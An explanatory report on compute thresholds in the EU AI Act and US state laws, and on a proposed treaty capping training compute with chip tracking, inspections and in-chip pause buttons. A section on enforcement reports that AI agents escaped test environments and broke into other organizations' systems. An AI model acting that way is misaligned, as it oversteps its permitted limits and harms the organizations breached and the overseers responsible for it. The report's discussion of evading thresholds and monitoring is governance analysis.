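The model is over the threshold. But developers don't have to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because they often can't tell it from other public text. If this developer published all 25 trillion tokens, its total would drop to about 7.4 × 10²⁴, below the threshold, even though the model would be the same. The exemption makes sense for somebody who collects other people's synthetic text from the internet, but much less for the company that generated it.

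Distillation leaves a larger gap. A developer that distills a small model from a large one does not have to count the compute used to train the large one, although a developer that merges the weights of several models must count the training of all of them. A company could therefore copy much of a 10²⁶ FLOP model's ability into a student model whose counted compute is far below 10²⁵ FLOP. The December 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. New York later aligned its definition with California's, which has no such clause.

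California's rule counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The rule doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue that the compute used to generate it doesn't count.

Even the basic formula needs care. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, a common design called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

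6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would wrongly place V3 at 6 × 10²⁵, well above the European threshold. The Commission avoids this mistake by recommending the formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for each token.

### When does a modified model become a new one?

Thousands of people alter open-weight models, and it would be unreasonable to treat each of them as the developer of a frontier system. In Europe, a person who modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. If that person can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. SB 1047 used a similar proportion, with a limit of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for fine-tuning a model above 10²⁶.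 The Commission treats all later training by the original developer as part of the same model.

A third of the original training compute is a high limit. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens, which can be enough to remove many of its safeguards, takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The limit for that model would be 2.1 × 10²⁴, half a million times as much. The rule will therefore cover a company that does a second large training run on somebody else's model, but not a person who makes a safe model unsafe over a weekend. The European Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the limit and calls the rule primarily forward-looking.

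### Checking a declared figure

Developers calculate their own training compute. In Europe, a developer must estimate the total before the large training run begins, since it has to plan the hardware by then, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. In the notification, it gives the figure to two significant digits and explains its method. The estimate may be off by up to 30 percent, so a developer could honestly declare 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that ended up right at the threshold.

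The guidelines offer two ways to estimate, which is useful to a regulator because one can check the other. A developer can start from the model and the data, as in C ≈ 6ND. Or it can start from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips (not parameters, as in the other formula), L the number of seconds they ran, H their peak speed and U the share of that speed they actually achieved. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its invoices show that it rented 10,000 H100s for 40 days. An H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so at full speed the chips would have done

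10,000 × 3,456,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The declared figure implies that the chips achieved only 26 percent of their peak. At 40 percent, roughly the rate assumed earlier, the total would be 1.4 × 10²⁵. A low percentage can have innocent causes, since chips fail and developers use them for other work. But it gives the regulator a specific question to ask, and electricity bills and the cloud company's logs can help answer it.

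Examining the finished model helps less, because its weights show how many parameters it has but not how many tokens the developer trained it on. So the check depends on records and on employees who are willing to talk. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has opened a whistleblower channel. These checks work only for training runs that the regulator knows about, and finding undeclared runs is a separate and harder problem.

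### How fast do better methods erode a threshold?

A threshold stays where the legislature put it while methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, then after t years a developer needs

C(t) = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

For a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, the table shows how much compute it would take after three years at several rates, and how long a small laboratory with a hundred H100s would need.

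| Rate of progress | Compute needed after three years | Time on 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ FLOP | 8 years |
| Halving every 14 months | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 months |
| Threefold a year | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.5 months |
| Sixfold a year | 4.6 × 10²² FLOP | 13 days |

At the sixfold rate, a model that would have had to meet the EU's strictest duties falls below even the 10²³ FLOP guideline for general-purpose models. The same arithmetic would apply to a fixed cap, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in one proposed treaty.

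The rate is very uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, used more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023 to separate the gains due to better methods from those due to scale. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent range of five to 14 months. That is a little under threefold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the current rate was about fourfold a year. Later work at Epoch AI, which put scores from many tests on a common scale, gave a central estimate of about sixfold, again with wide uncertainty.

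The estimates differ partly because Ho and Besiroglu's group measured how well models predict text, whereas the later estimate used tests of practical skills, where newer training methods have helped more. Outsiders also have to guess how much compute went into most of the leading models, because companies no longer publish it.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, raises a more basic objection. Earlier work had implied an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small models with and without the main inventions of that period and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. Progress at small scale has therefore been much slower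 than the headline rates. If the team is right, the bottom rows of the table overstate what a hundred-chip laboratory could do through better methods alone. But such a laboratory could also distill a larger company's model, which the experiments were not designed to measure.

Training compute for the leading models has been growing about fourfold a year, so a threshold that only a handful of models passed in 2023 now covers many that are no longer among the most advanced. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. A regulator who wants to cover only the most advanced models should raise the threshold, but one who worries about a particular danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, should lower it, because training a model with that ability takes less compute every year and the ability remains dangerous even after better models appear.

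European law leans toward the first aim, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models of the day. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) justifies letting older models drop out of that category on the grounds that society may adapt to them. This is reasonable for a model that writes convincing spam, but less so for one that helps people make weapons, because defenses may take much longer than three years to build.

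### Does compute still track capability?

The thresholds are based on the observation that models trained with more compute are usually more capable. This pattern still holds over several orders of magnitude, and nobody has built a leading general-purpose model with 10²² FLOP. The pattern has become less reliable among models of roughly similar size.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was clearly better on most tests than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably taken less compute to train. OpenAI has not published either total, so Epoch inferred this from prices, speed and the company's available hardware. OpenAI had found that it could improve a smaller model faster by using more compute for reinforcement learning than by repeating GPT-4.5's initial training run. Epoch expected the reversal to be temporary, since reinforcement learning would soon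 need far more compute. Both models almost certainly took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the reversal would not have affected their status in Europe. It could have affected GPT-5's status under the American laws, because GPT-5 may have taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

DeepSeek's R1 is a more serious case for Europe. DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning to V3 and released it in January 2025, with results close to those of OpenAI's best available model on mathematics and programming tests. The company put the cost of the extra training at $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for training V3. R1's total training compute was therefore probably between 3 and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around a third of the threshold. If V3 had learned partly from American models' outputs, as OpenAI has alleged, the European rules would not count the compute used to train those models. The Commission could designate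 a model like R1 on other grounds, but only after becoming aware of it.

Computation at inference also weakens the link between training compute and capability. In 2024 OpenAI tested its o1 model on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The model solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt at each. It solved 83 percent when it made 64 attempts and gave the most common answer, and 93 percent when a scoring program picked the best of 1,000 attempts. Training compute was the same in all three cases, so a threshold based on it doesn't account for these gains. Some tasks benefit less because their answers are harder to compare than the short answers to mathematics problems. A user who wants a thousand attempts at everything also needs a thousand times the hardware, so controls on chips would still have some effect.

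### An outdated number or a first filter?

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, so governments that rely on a fixed compute threshold are likely to misjudge which models are dangerous. GPT-5 and R1 are evidence for her argument.

Heim and Koessler (2024) reply in *Training Compute Thresholds* that critics expect too much of the threshold. They think it should serve as an initial filter to identify models worth a closer look, which regulators would then assess using other evidence. The filter is easy to apply and exempts almost every small company and university. The European Commission takes the same position, calling compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one currently available.

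A good defense of the European design is that the Commission can change the thresholds without a new law. The preamble to the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes 10²⁵ as an initial figure that officials should adjust over time and supplement with tests of capability. The European Commission's *Article 51* is binding and requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

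But the defense depends on somebody updating the filter, and so far nobody has. The official text still set the threshold at 10²⁵ on July 27, 2026. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note from early that year listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens more models to pass the threshold within months. California's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

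A system with an out-of-date threshold can still be useful. If the threshold is too low, officials mostly waste time on models that are no longer exceptional, which leaves them less time for the dangerous ones. Missing a capable model far below the threshold is more worrying, and in that case the EU's power to designate models is more useful than any particular threshold.

### Capability, revenue and developer tests

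The most direct alternative is to test what a model can do. The AI Act already lets the Commission consider a model's performance, the size and quality of its training data, and how many businesses and people use it. A capability test would have caught R1. But a thief could copy a model's weights before anyone had run the test. Results also depend on how hard the testers try, and a developer that wants to avoid extra duties has little reason to try hard. Capability tests therefore work better as a second stage than as the only trigger.

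Revenue is the easiest figure to check, since companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. California and New York both set the threshold at $500 million, which exempts small developers from the heavier duties. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the New York law distinguishes "large" frontier developers from ordinary ones much as California's does, and ordinary ones must still publish a transparency report before they deploy a new model. But revenue has little to do with danger. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion within a year without selling a product, so it could train a very powerful model and still count as small.

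SB 1047 used the cost of training, so its coverage would have depended on the price of computing. At the working rate assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million H100-hours, which would exceed the bill's $100 million threshold only if an H100 rented for more than about $1.44 an hour. Had the bill become law, a model trained with the same number of operations would have fallen outside it once prices dropped below that level, regardless of what the model could do.

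Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) proposes regulating companies rather than individual models, with spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. A company that spent, for example, a billion dollars a year would have duties covering everything it did, including models it used only internally. It could not avoid those duties by splitting its training into stages, publishing its synthetic data or spending more on inference. The approach suits the present industry because few companies can afford frontier work. It would not cover a small group that distills or modifies a powerful model, and a newcomer could build a dangerous model before its annual spending reached the threshold.

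A sensible law would probably combine these tests. Regulators could use spending to identify the companies in advance, compute to learn when one of them was starting a large run, and capability tests to decide which finished models need the strictest precautions. The EU already uses compute and capability tests. California uses compute and revenue, but it applies the revenue test only to developers that have crossed the compute threshold, so the revenue test narrows the law and can't catch anything that the compute threshold misses.

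### Enforcement so far

European duties took effect a year before breaches could be punished. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

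The office sent its first requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in Europe. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. The office asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. None of the requests seems to have involved a dispute over a compute figure.

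Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into other organizations' systems, and in October the Commission asked both companies for details. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that officials planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

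The companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before they reach the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are exempt. The guidelines partly support this warning, since they treat a model as being on the market if a company needs it internally to provide a service to others. But under the official's reading, the law would apply only after the accident it was supposed to prevent, and a court may not accept that the law applies even then.

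Critics also doubt that the AI Office can check what developers tell it. An open letter to EU leaders in November, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. Under draft rules, however, the office could have up to ten years to impose a fine, because six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period for doing so, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

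American penalties are much smaller. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, while the European maximum for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover would be €600 million.

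## A proposed treaty to cap training compute

A compute cap would forbid large training runs outright, unlike the compute thresholds now in law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty centered on such a cap. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which published the draft in November 2025. They doubt that developers will learn to control superintelligence before building it, and want to halt its development until that problem is solved, which could take decades.

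The United States and China would run the treaty through a two-member Executive Council, which could later admit others. A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate inspections and adjust the limits, and either country could veto its decisions. Other states would have a reason to join, because only members could buy AI chips or the machines that make them.

### The four limits

| Limit | What applies above it |
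|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP in one training run | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run |
| 10²³ FLOP of post-training (further training of an existing model) | Forbidden |
| 10²⁴ FLOP in one training run | Forbidden |
| 16 H100-equivalents in one group of chips | The chips must be in a declared, monitored site |

The 10²⁴ cap is low, at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American ones. By the 6ND formula, a developer could train a 30-billion-parameter model on about 5.5 trillion tokens before reaching it. Training DeepSeek's V3 took more than three times the cap. Scher and colleagues set the cap below the level at which they expect danger from 2025 algorithms, to leave a margin for better algorithms.

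They estimate that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, since many have public weights that nobody can withdraw. The limit on post-training is meant to stop anyone from improving them much.

The limit on chips makes the limit on training enforceable. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. If 16 of them achieve 40 percent of that, they do

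16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

which is about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year. They would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A small group of chips can therefore stay outside the inspection system without being much use for a forbidden run.

Scher and colleagues get two years instead of five because they assume that the chips run at 50 percent of peak speed and use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Two years is a small margin for a treaty meant to last decades, though the Technical Body could lower the limit, for example to eight chips. Developers couldn't reduce their official total by using shorter numbers, because the draft counts each operation in full.

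The same 16 chips could reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP much sooner, in about six months at the slower rate or ten weeks at the faster one. Small changes, such as removing a model's safeguards, take far less compute and would remain legal and unsupervised.

The draft sets the limit at 16 partly because few private individuals would ever own that many H100s. In 2025, 16 of them cost about $500,000. The draft also limits the total memory of an unmonitored group of chips to that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), by one of the draft's four authors, puts the weights of the largest open models at around 1,000 gigabytes. An unmonitored group could therefore hold and run the best open-weight models of its time. The draft assumes those models are harmless, but the cap would offer little protection if anyone published the weights of a dangerous one.

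Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be legal under close supervision. The developer would have to show the Technical Body its code and data before training and use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors from the United States and China would be at the site, and either country could refuse permission. The Technical Body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt work such as medical software or self-driving cars, even above the cap, unless either country objected.

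So an American company would need a Chinese inspector's signature to train a model that many university groups could afford. Few companies would willingly accept this requirement, which is one of the clearest signs of how demanding the draft treaty is.

### Finding the chips that already exist

The treaty would start with hardware that people have already bought. Members would have 120 days to locate every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, move the chips to declared sites where necessary, and submit a register with serial numbers. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

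Large data centers are hard to hide. Eight H100 chips draw 10.2 kilowatts, so a site with 100,000 of them draws about 128 megawatts before cooling. It needs a substation and high-voltage lines, which show up even in commercial satellite images, and its heat shows up in infrared images. A builder could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and visible. Someone could also put the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of power, such as an aluminum smelter, so Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every smelter.

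Investigators can also find a site through sales records and witnesses. Chip makers and server companies have years of sales records. Building a data center takes electricians, cooling engineers and equipment suppliers, any of whom might answer an investigator's questions or report the project unprompted.

Most of these signs are weaker at smaller sites. According to the draft, intelligence agencies could probably find data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Detection is uncertain at 1,000 and likely to be quite difficult below 100. Sixteen H100s fit in two machines and draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as two or three home car chargers. The table gives the draft's timetable and adds power use, calculated at the rate above.

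| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Authorities should register it by | Are satellites useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 128 MW | 3 hours | Day 1 | Very |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 28 hours | Day 1 | Very |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat |
| 100 | 130 kW | 117 days | Day 100 | No |
| 16 | 20 kW | 2 years | Year 2 | No |
| 1 | 1.3 kW | 32 years | Never | No |

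The timetable makes sense because, for most sizes, the authorities would register a group of chips at about the time it could first finish a forbidden run, or a little before. But it conflicts with the treaty's own text, which requires members to find every group above the limit within 120 days. If the authors expect the smallest groups to take until the second year, most members would unintentionally break the treaty in its first few months. A staged deadline, which they discuss as an alternative, would match the schedule they expect and make it easier to tell deliberate cheating from slow administration.

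For small sites, investigators would have to rely on sales records, black-market informants, undercover purchases, whistleblowers and offers to buy chips back. Smuggled chips are a particular problem because sales records don't show where they went. Scher and colleagues assume that between 100,000 and a million H100s have already been smuggled into China.

The number of chips that remain hidden matters, not their share of the total. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had more than 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a search that missed only one in a thousand would leave 20,000. At the working rate used throughout, those chips could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in a day and a half and a 10²⁶ FLOP run in under five months if they were all in one place. Gathering them would create a 26-megawatt site that satellites could find, so the search doesn't have to be perfect, but it has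 to be much better than any existing count of chips.

### Tracking new chips and inspecting the sites

New chips are easier to follow because so few factories make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that only two or three of TSMC's plants probably support the process behind most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Monitors would follow each chip from the factory through packaging, testing and assembly to its installation at a declared site. A factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips.

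The draft restricts chip-making equipment more tightly than chips. Members could normally trade chips among themselves, but a sale of the equipment would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council. Chips become obsolete within several years, whereas a country that built its own factories and then left the treaty could supply itself for much longer.

Once the chips are at a declared site, inspectors would count them and install cameras and seals, as nuclear inspectors do. They would also have to test the machines. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly showed American officials fake servers, and inspectors would have to expect a government to put at least as much effort into deceiving them. A site's owner would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

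Under the draft, a member could request a challenge inspection of an undeclared site it finds suspicious. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and inspectors could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

A challenge inspection would need the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Russia has the same protection under the biological weapons treaty. The two governments would still have their own satellites, spies and informants, and a refusal would look bad. But this is a serious weakness in the draft, because the countries with the power to refuse are also the ones most able to build a forbidden model. Letting a request go ahead unless several members objected would remove the weakness, but it would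 require a larger council.

### Telling training from inference

People could go on using existing models under the treaty, so inspectors would have to establish what the chips in a monitored site were doing. This is much harder than counting them. A site with 10,000 H100s does about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year of steady work. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP is less than 1 percent of that:

10²⁴ ÷ (1.3 × 10²⁶) ≈ 0.8 percent

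To show that it could not have trained a forbidden model, the site would have to account for more than 99 percent of its chip time, or more than 99.9 percent if it had 100,000 chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this "compute accounting." The operator logs everything its chips have done, and inspectors rerun a sample of the logged work to check that the results match. The inspectors would need a computer that both sides trusted to keep the operator's secrets and not to falsify the results, which the paper describes as difficult.

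Software can also estimate what chips are doing from their power use, network traffic and memory activity. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that such programs have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Those users were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the programs on people trying to evade them. Even if the programs were equally accurate in those cases, 95 percent would be too low on its own. If a program misclassified 5 percent of the chip time at the 10,000-chip site, the unexplained work would be more than six times the cap.

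A simpler method is to limit the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data to keep their copies of the model consistent, while a chip answering a user's question needs to send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections among them and very slow ones to everything else. The group could run a large model but could not efficiently join a big training run. In 2024, they thought operators could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment and without letting inspectors see any code.

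If none of this satisfied the inspectors, the draft would require the owner to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off, which would be easy. But shutting the chips down would also destroy their economic value, so governments would have much less reason to accept the treaty.

### Which methods work today?

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI hardware and rated how ready each was. The table gives the main examples.

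| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Physical inspections, cloud companies' billing records, rough power monitoring, analysis of trade data, export controls |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers, software that verifies a chip's location |
| Needs research and development | Counters on the chip that measure FLOP, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, off-switches built into chips |
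| Speculative | Training that can start only when several governments approve it cryptographically |

The methods a treaty needs most, those for checking whether an operator's claims are true, are the least mature. Of the six in the survey, only physical inspection is usable now. The ratings are based on published work, so they could miss something that a government or chip company has developed in secret, but no government would rely on a rival's secret technology.

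Location checks are among the more promising methods. A server sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Repeating the check with several servers narrows down the chip's location. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method depends on the key staying inside the chip, because anyone who extracted it could answer from a place where the chip isn't.

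Counting operations on the chip itself would take longer. The H100 already has counters that measure its work, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering by the owner. Ansari quotes an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure versions and another four years to get them into wide use. A project begun in 2026 might finish between 2031 and 2034. But Scher and colleagues think engineers could add security devices to existing chips in one or two years once inspectors knew where the chips were.

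The hardware may not need to be perfectly secure. Ansari argues that it should be tamper-evident, so that an attack leaves traces inspectors can find, as with the seals on nuclear material. A government laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but repeating the attack on thousands would be slow and expensive. He worries more about a government inserting a weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in the series.

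Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors can make up for the lack of better methods with more access until those methods exist. This makes a treaty technically possible sooner than Ansari's ratings might suggest, but it would be politically difficult. A government that wanted the treaty now would have to let a rival's inspectors into its most valuable data centers for years, and the history of the biological weapons talks suggests that governments are reluctant to accept even much milder inspections.

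### Distributed training

The draft assumes that a dangerous training run needs a large site. Distributed training could undermine that assumption and let developers evade a registration rule based on chip count alone. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines this problem by simulating evasion scenarios.

The paper rates four countermeasures as the most effective: tracking chips, whistleblower programs, limits on the memory as well as the computing power of unregistered hardware, and ordinary intelligence and police work. It rates monitoring internet traffic and capping the bandwidth available to AI sites low, because a capable developer could easily evade both. The MIRI draft already includes a memory limit. Barnett adds that a treaty could lower the number of chips allowed outside monitored sites, although inspectors would then have many more places to find.

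The doubts about bandwidth also make verification at declared sites look harder. Scher and Thiergart's most promising way of allowing inference while preventing training was to use slow connections, which works only as long as training needs fast ones. Ansari also thinks limits on connections are becoming less useful. The draft would ban research on distributed training for this reason, but companies and academics have already published a good deal of it.

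How soon this will matter is uncertain. Ansari cites reports that startups have used computers on different continents to train models of up to 10 billion parameters, which is far below the frontier. It is also unclear whether the methods can keep up with the largest centralized runs, but they could threaten this treaty even if they can't, because its cap is well below the frontier.

Scher and Thiergart had already concluded that governments should track chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Someone who trains a model across many sites still has to get chips from the same factories. This approach seems right for chips that haven't been sold yet. Tracking helps less with the millions already in use, so each year without a register makes the eventual search harder.

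### A pause button inside the chip

Ramiah and colleagues have proposed a different design, called a Global Compute Pause Button. As Ansari describes it, each AI chip would have a tamper-proof counter that stopped the chip when it reached a set number of operations. The chip would also need a license that the authorities renewed periodically, and a worldwide registry would list every chip.

Both designs would limit training by counting FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would watch the site and governments would punish violations afterwards, while a pause button would stop the chip from working wherever it was, even if someone had smuggled it there. This would solve the problem export controls face once a chip has left the country. It might also reduce the need for foreign inspectors in sensitive buildings.

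The electronics need not take up much space. One design that Ansari discusses would scatter 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and each able to disable part of the chip. Together they would use at most

10,000 × 40,000 = 4 × 10⁸ transistors

or half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against physical attacks.

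The disadvantages are that nobody has built such a chip for this purpose and that existing chips, which lack the mechanism, would keep working. The authorities also couldn't tell from a counter on each chip whether a thousand chips were working on the same model, so they would need some way to add up the totals. Somebody would also have to control the button, and if the United States did, every country that imported chips would depend on American permission to run its hospitals' and banks' software. Designers could require the consent of several governments, but Ansari rates that part of the technology as speculative.

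Countries could adopt the two proposals in sequence. The MIRI draft allows for remote off-switches as one of its verification methods, and the treaty could rely on inspections while engineers developed them. On present evidence, a treaty that depended on off-switches from the start would have to wait most of a decade.

### Secret projects and falling requirements

A government might sign the treaty and cheat by stockpiling chips before the rules took effect, as Barnett warns, or by refusing access to military data centers. Scher and colleagues answer that even a secret program has to buy its chips from traceable suppliers and recruit from a small profession. They estimate from the lists of contributors to leading models that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical. If many of them stopped publishing or changed jobs at once, foreign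 intelligence agencies would probably notice.

Biopreparat operated for fifteen years before a senior insider defected, which is a warning against relying too much on insiders to expose a secret program. An AI project would need far fewer people, making a leak less likely, but it would also need a large power supply and specialized chips that few companies make. For military sites, the draft treaty offers less physical access and more automated monitoring. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear weapons sites despite their deep distrust. That is a good precedent for giving inspectors access, but computing work is harder to verify than missiles, which are large objects that inspectors can count.

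Better methods could also make the cap obsolete. Scher and colleagues use the estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After three years, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. To keep the same protection against unmonitored chips, the Technical Body would have to cut the limit from 16 H100s to

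16 ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.6

so that a single H100 would need an inspector. After several more years the treaty would have to cover ordinary home computers, which the authors say would be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

To address this, the proposal would also restrict research into better methods, which makes the treaty depend on a second, more difficult ban. If that ban only slowed progress, the cap would last longer but would still eventually stop working. Evidence that methods have improved more slowly at small scale gives some reason to think that 16 chips would stay harmless for longer than the calculation implies, but it would be unwise to design a treaty that relies on this.

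Barnett argues that governments should not wait until the danger is clearer, because a cap works only if it comes before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model existed, governments would have to monitor inference too, even on the small number of chips needed to run it. The developer also could not prove that it had deleted every copy, because training leaves many copies on different machines. This is a strong argument for acting early, but nobody can say how early. Barnett accepts that there is no clear point of no return and that governments may recognize one only after they have passed it.

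### Surveillance, lost benefits and states that stay out

A state that tracks chips, reads training code and interviews researchers could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues concede this but think the alternative is worse, because a private company that built a superintelligence it could control might give one to ten people unrivaled power. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear plants, control exports and conduct extensive surveillance. To limit abuse, they propose narrow legal powers, international oversight and openness about how officials use those powers.

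Whether the treaty's additional surveillance is justified depends on how soon superintelligence will arrive. Someone who expects it within a few years would consider some surveillance a minor harm compared with the concentration of power it could prevent, while someone who thinks it is fifty years away would be accepting surveillance now to prevent something that might never happen. The risk of abuse also differs between countries. A register of chips would add little to what the Chinese government can already learn about its citizens, whereas mandatory interviews of researchers would be a big change in the United States.

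The benefits lost under the treaty would be hard to measure. People could keep using existing models and develop specialized ones, for example to design drugs. They would give up whatever more capable general models might have done for medicine, science or the economy, perhaps for decades. Investors have also put large sums into data centers on the assumption that models will keep improving. The authors accept these losses, including the loss of the American lead in AI, because they argue that no government would tolerate a 10 percent chance of human extinction from any other technology. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI at 10 percent or more, so most put it lower. The case for the treaty is therefore much stronger for readers who already share the authors' view of the risk.

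States that refuse to join would lose access to chips and face sanctions. If one of them still tried to build superintelligence, the draft would allow members to sabotage or bomb its data centers as a last resort. The same rule would apply to a country that left the treaty. A departing member would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips.

Scher and colleagues think the United States and China have enough influence to get nearly every other country to join, which is plausible for countries that depend on imported chips. They estimate that without worldwide enforcement, a halt by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint halt with China would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

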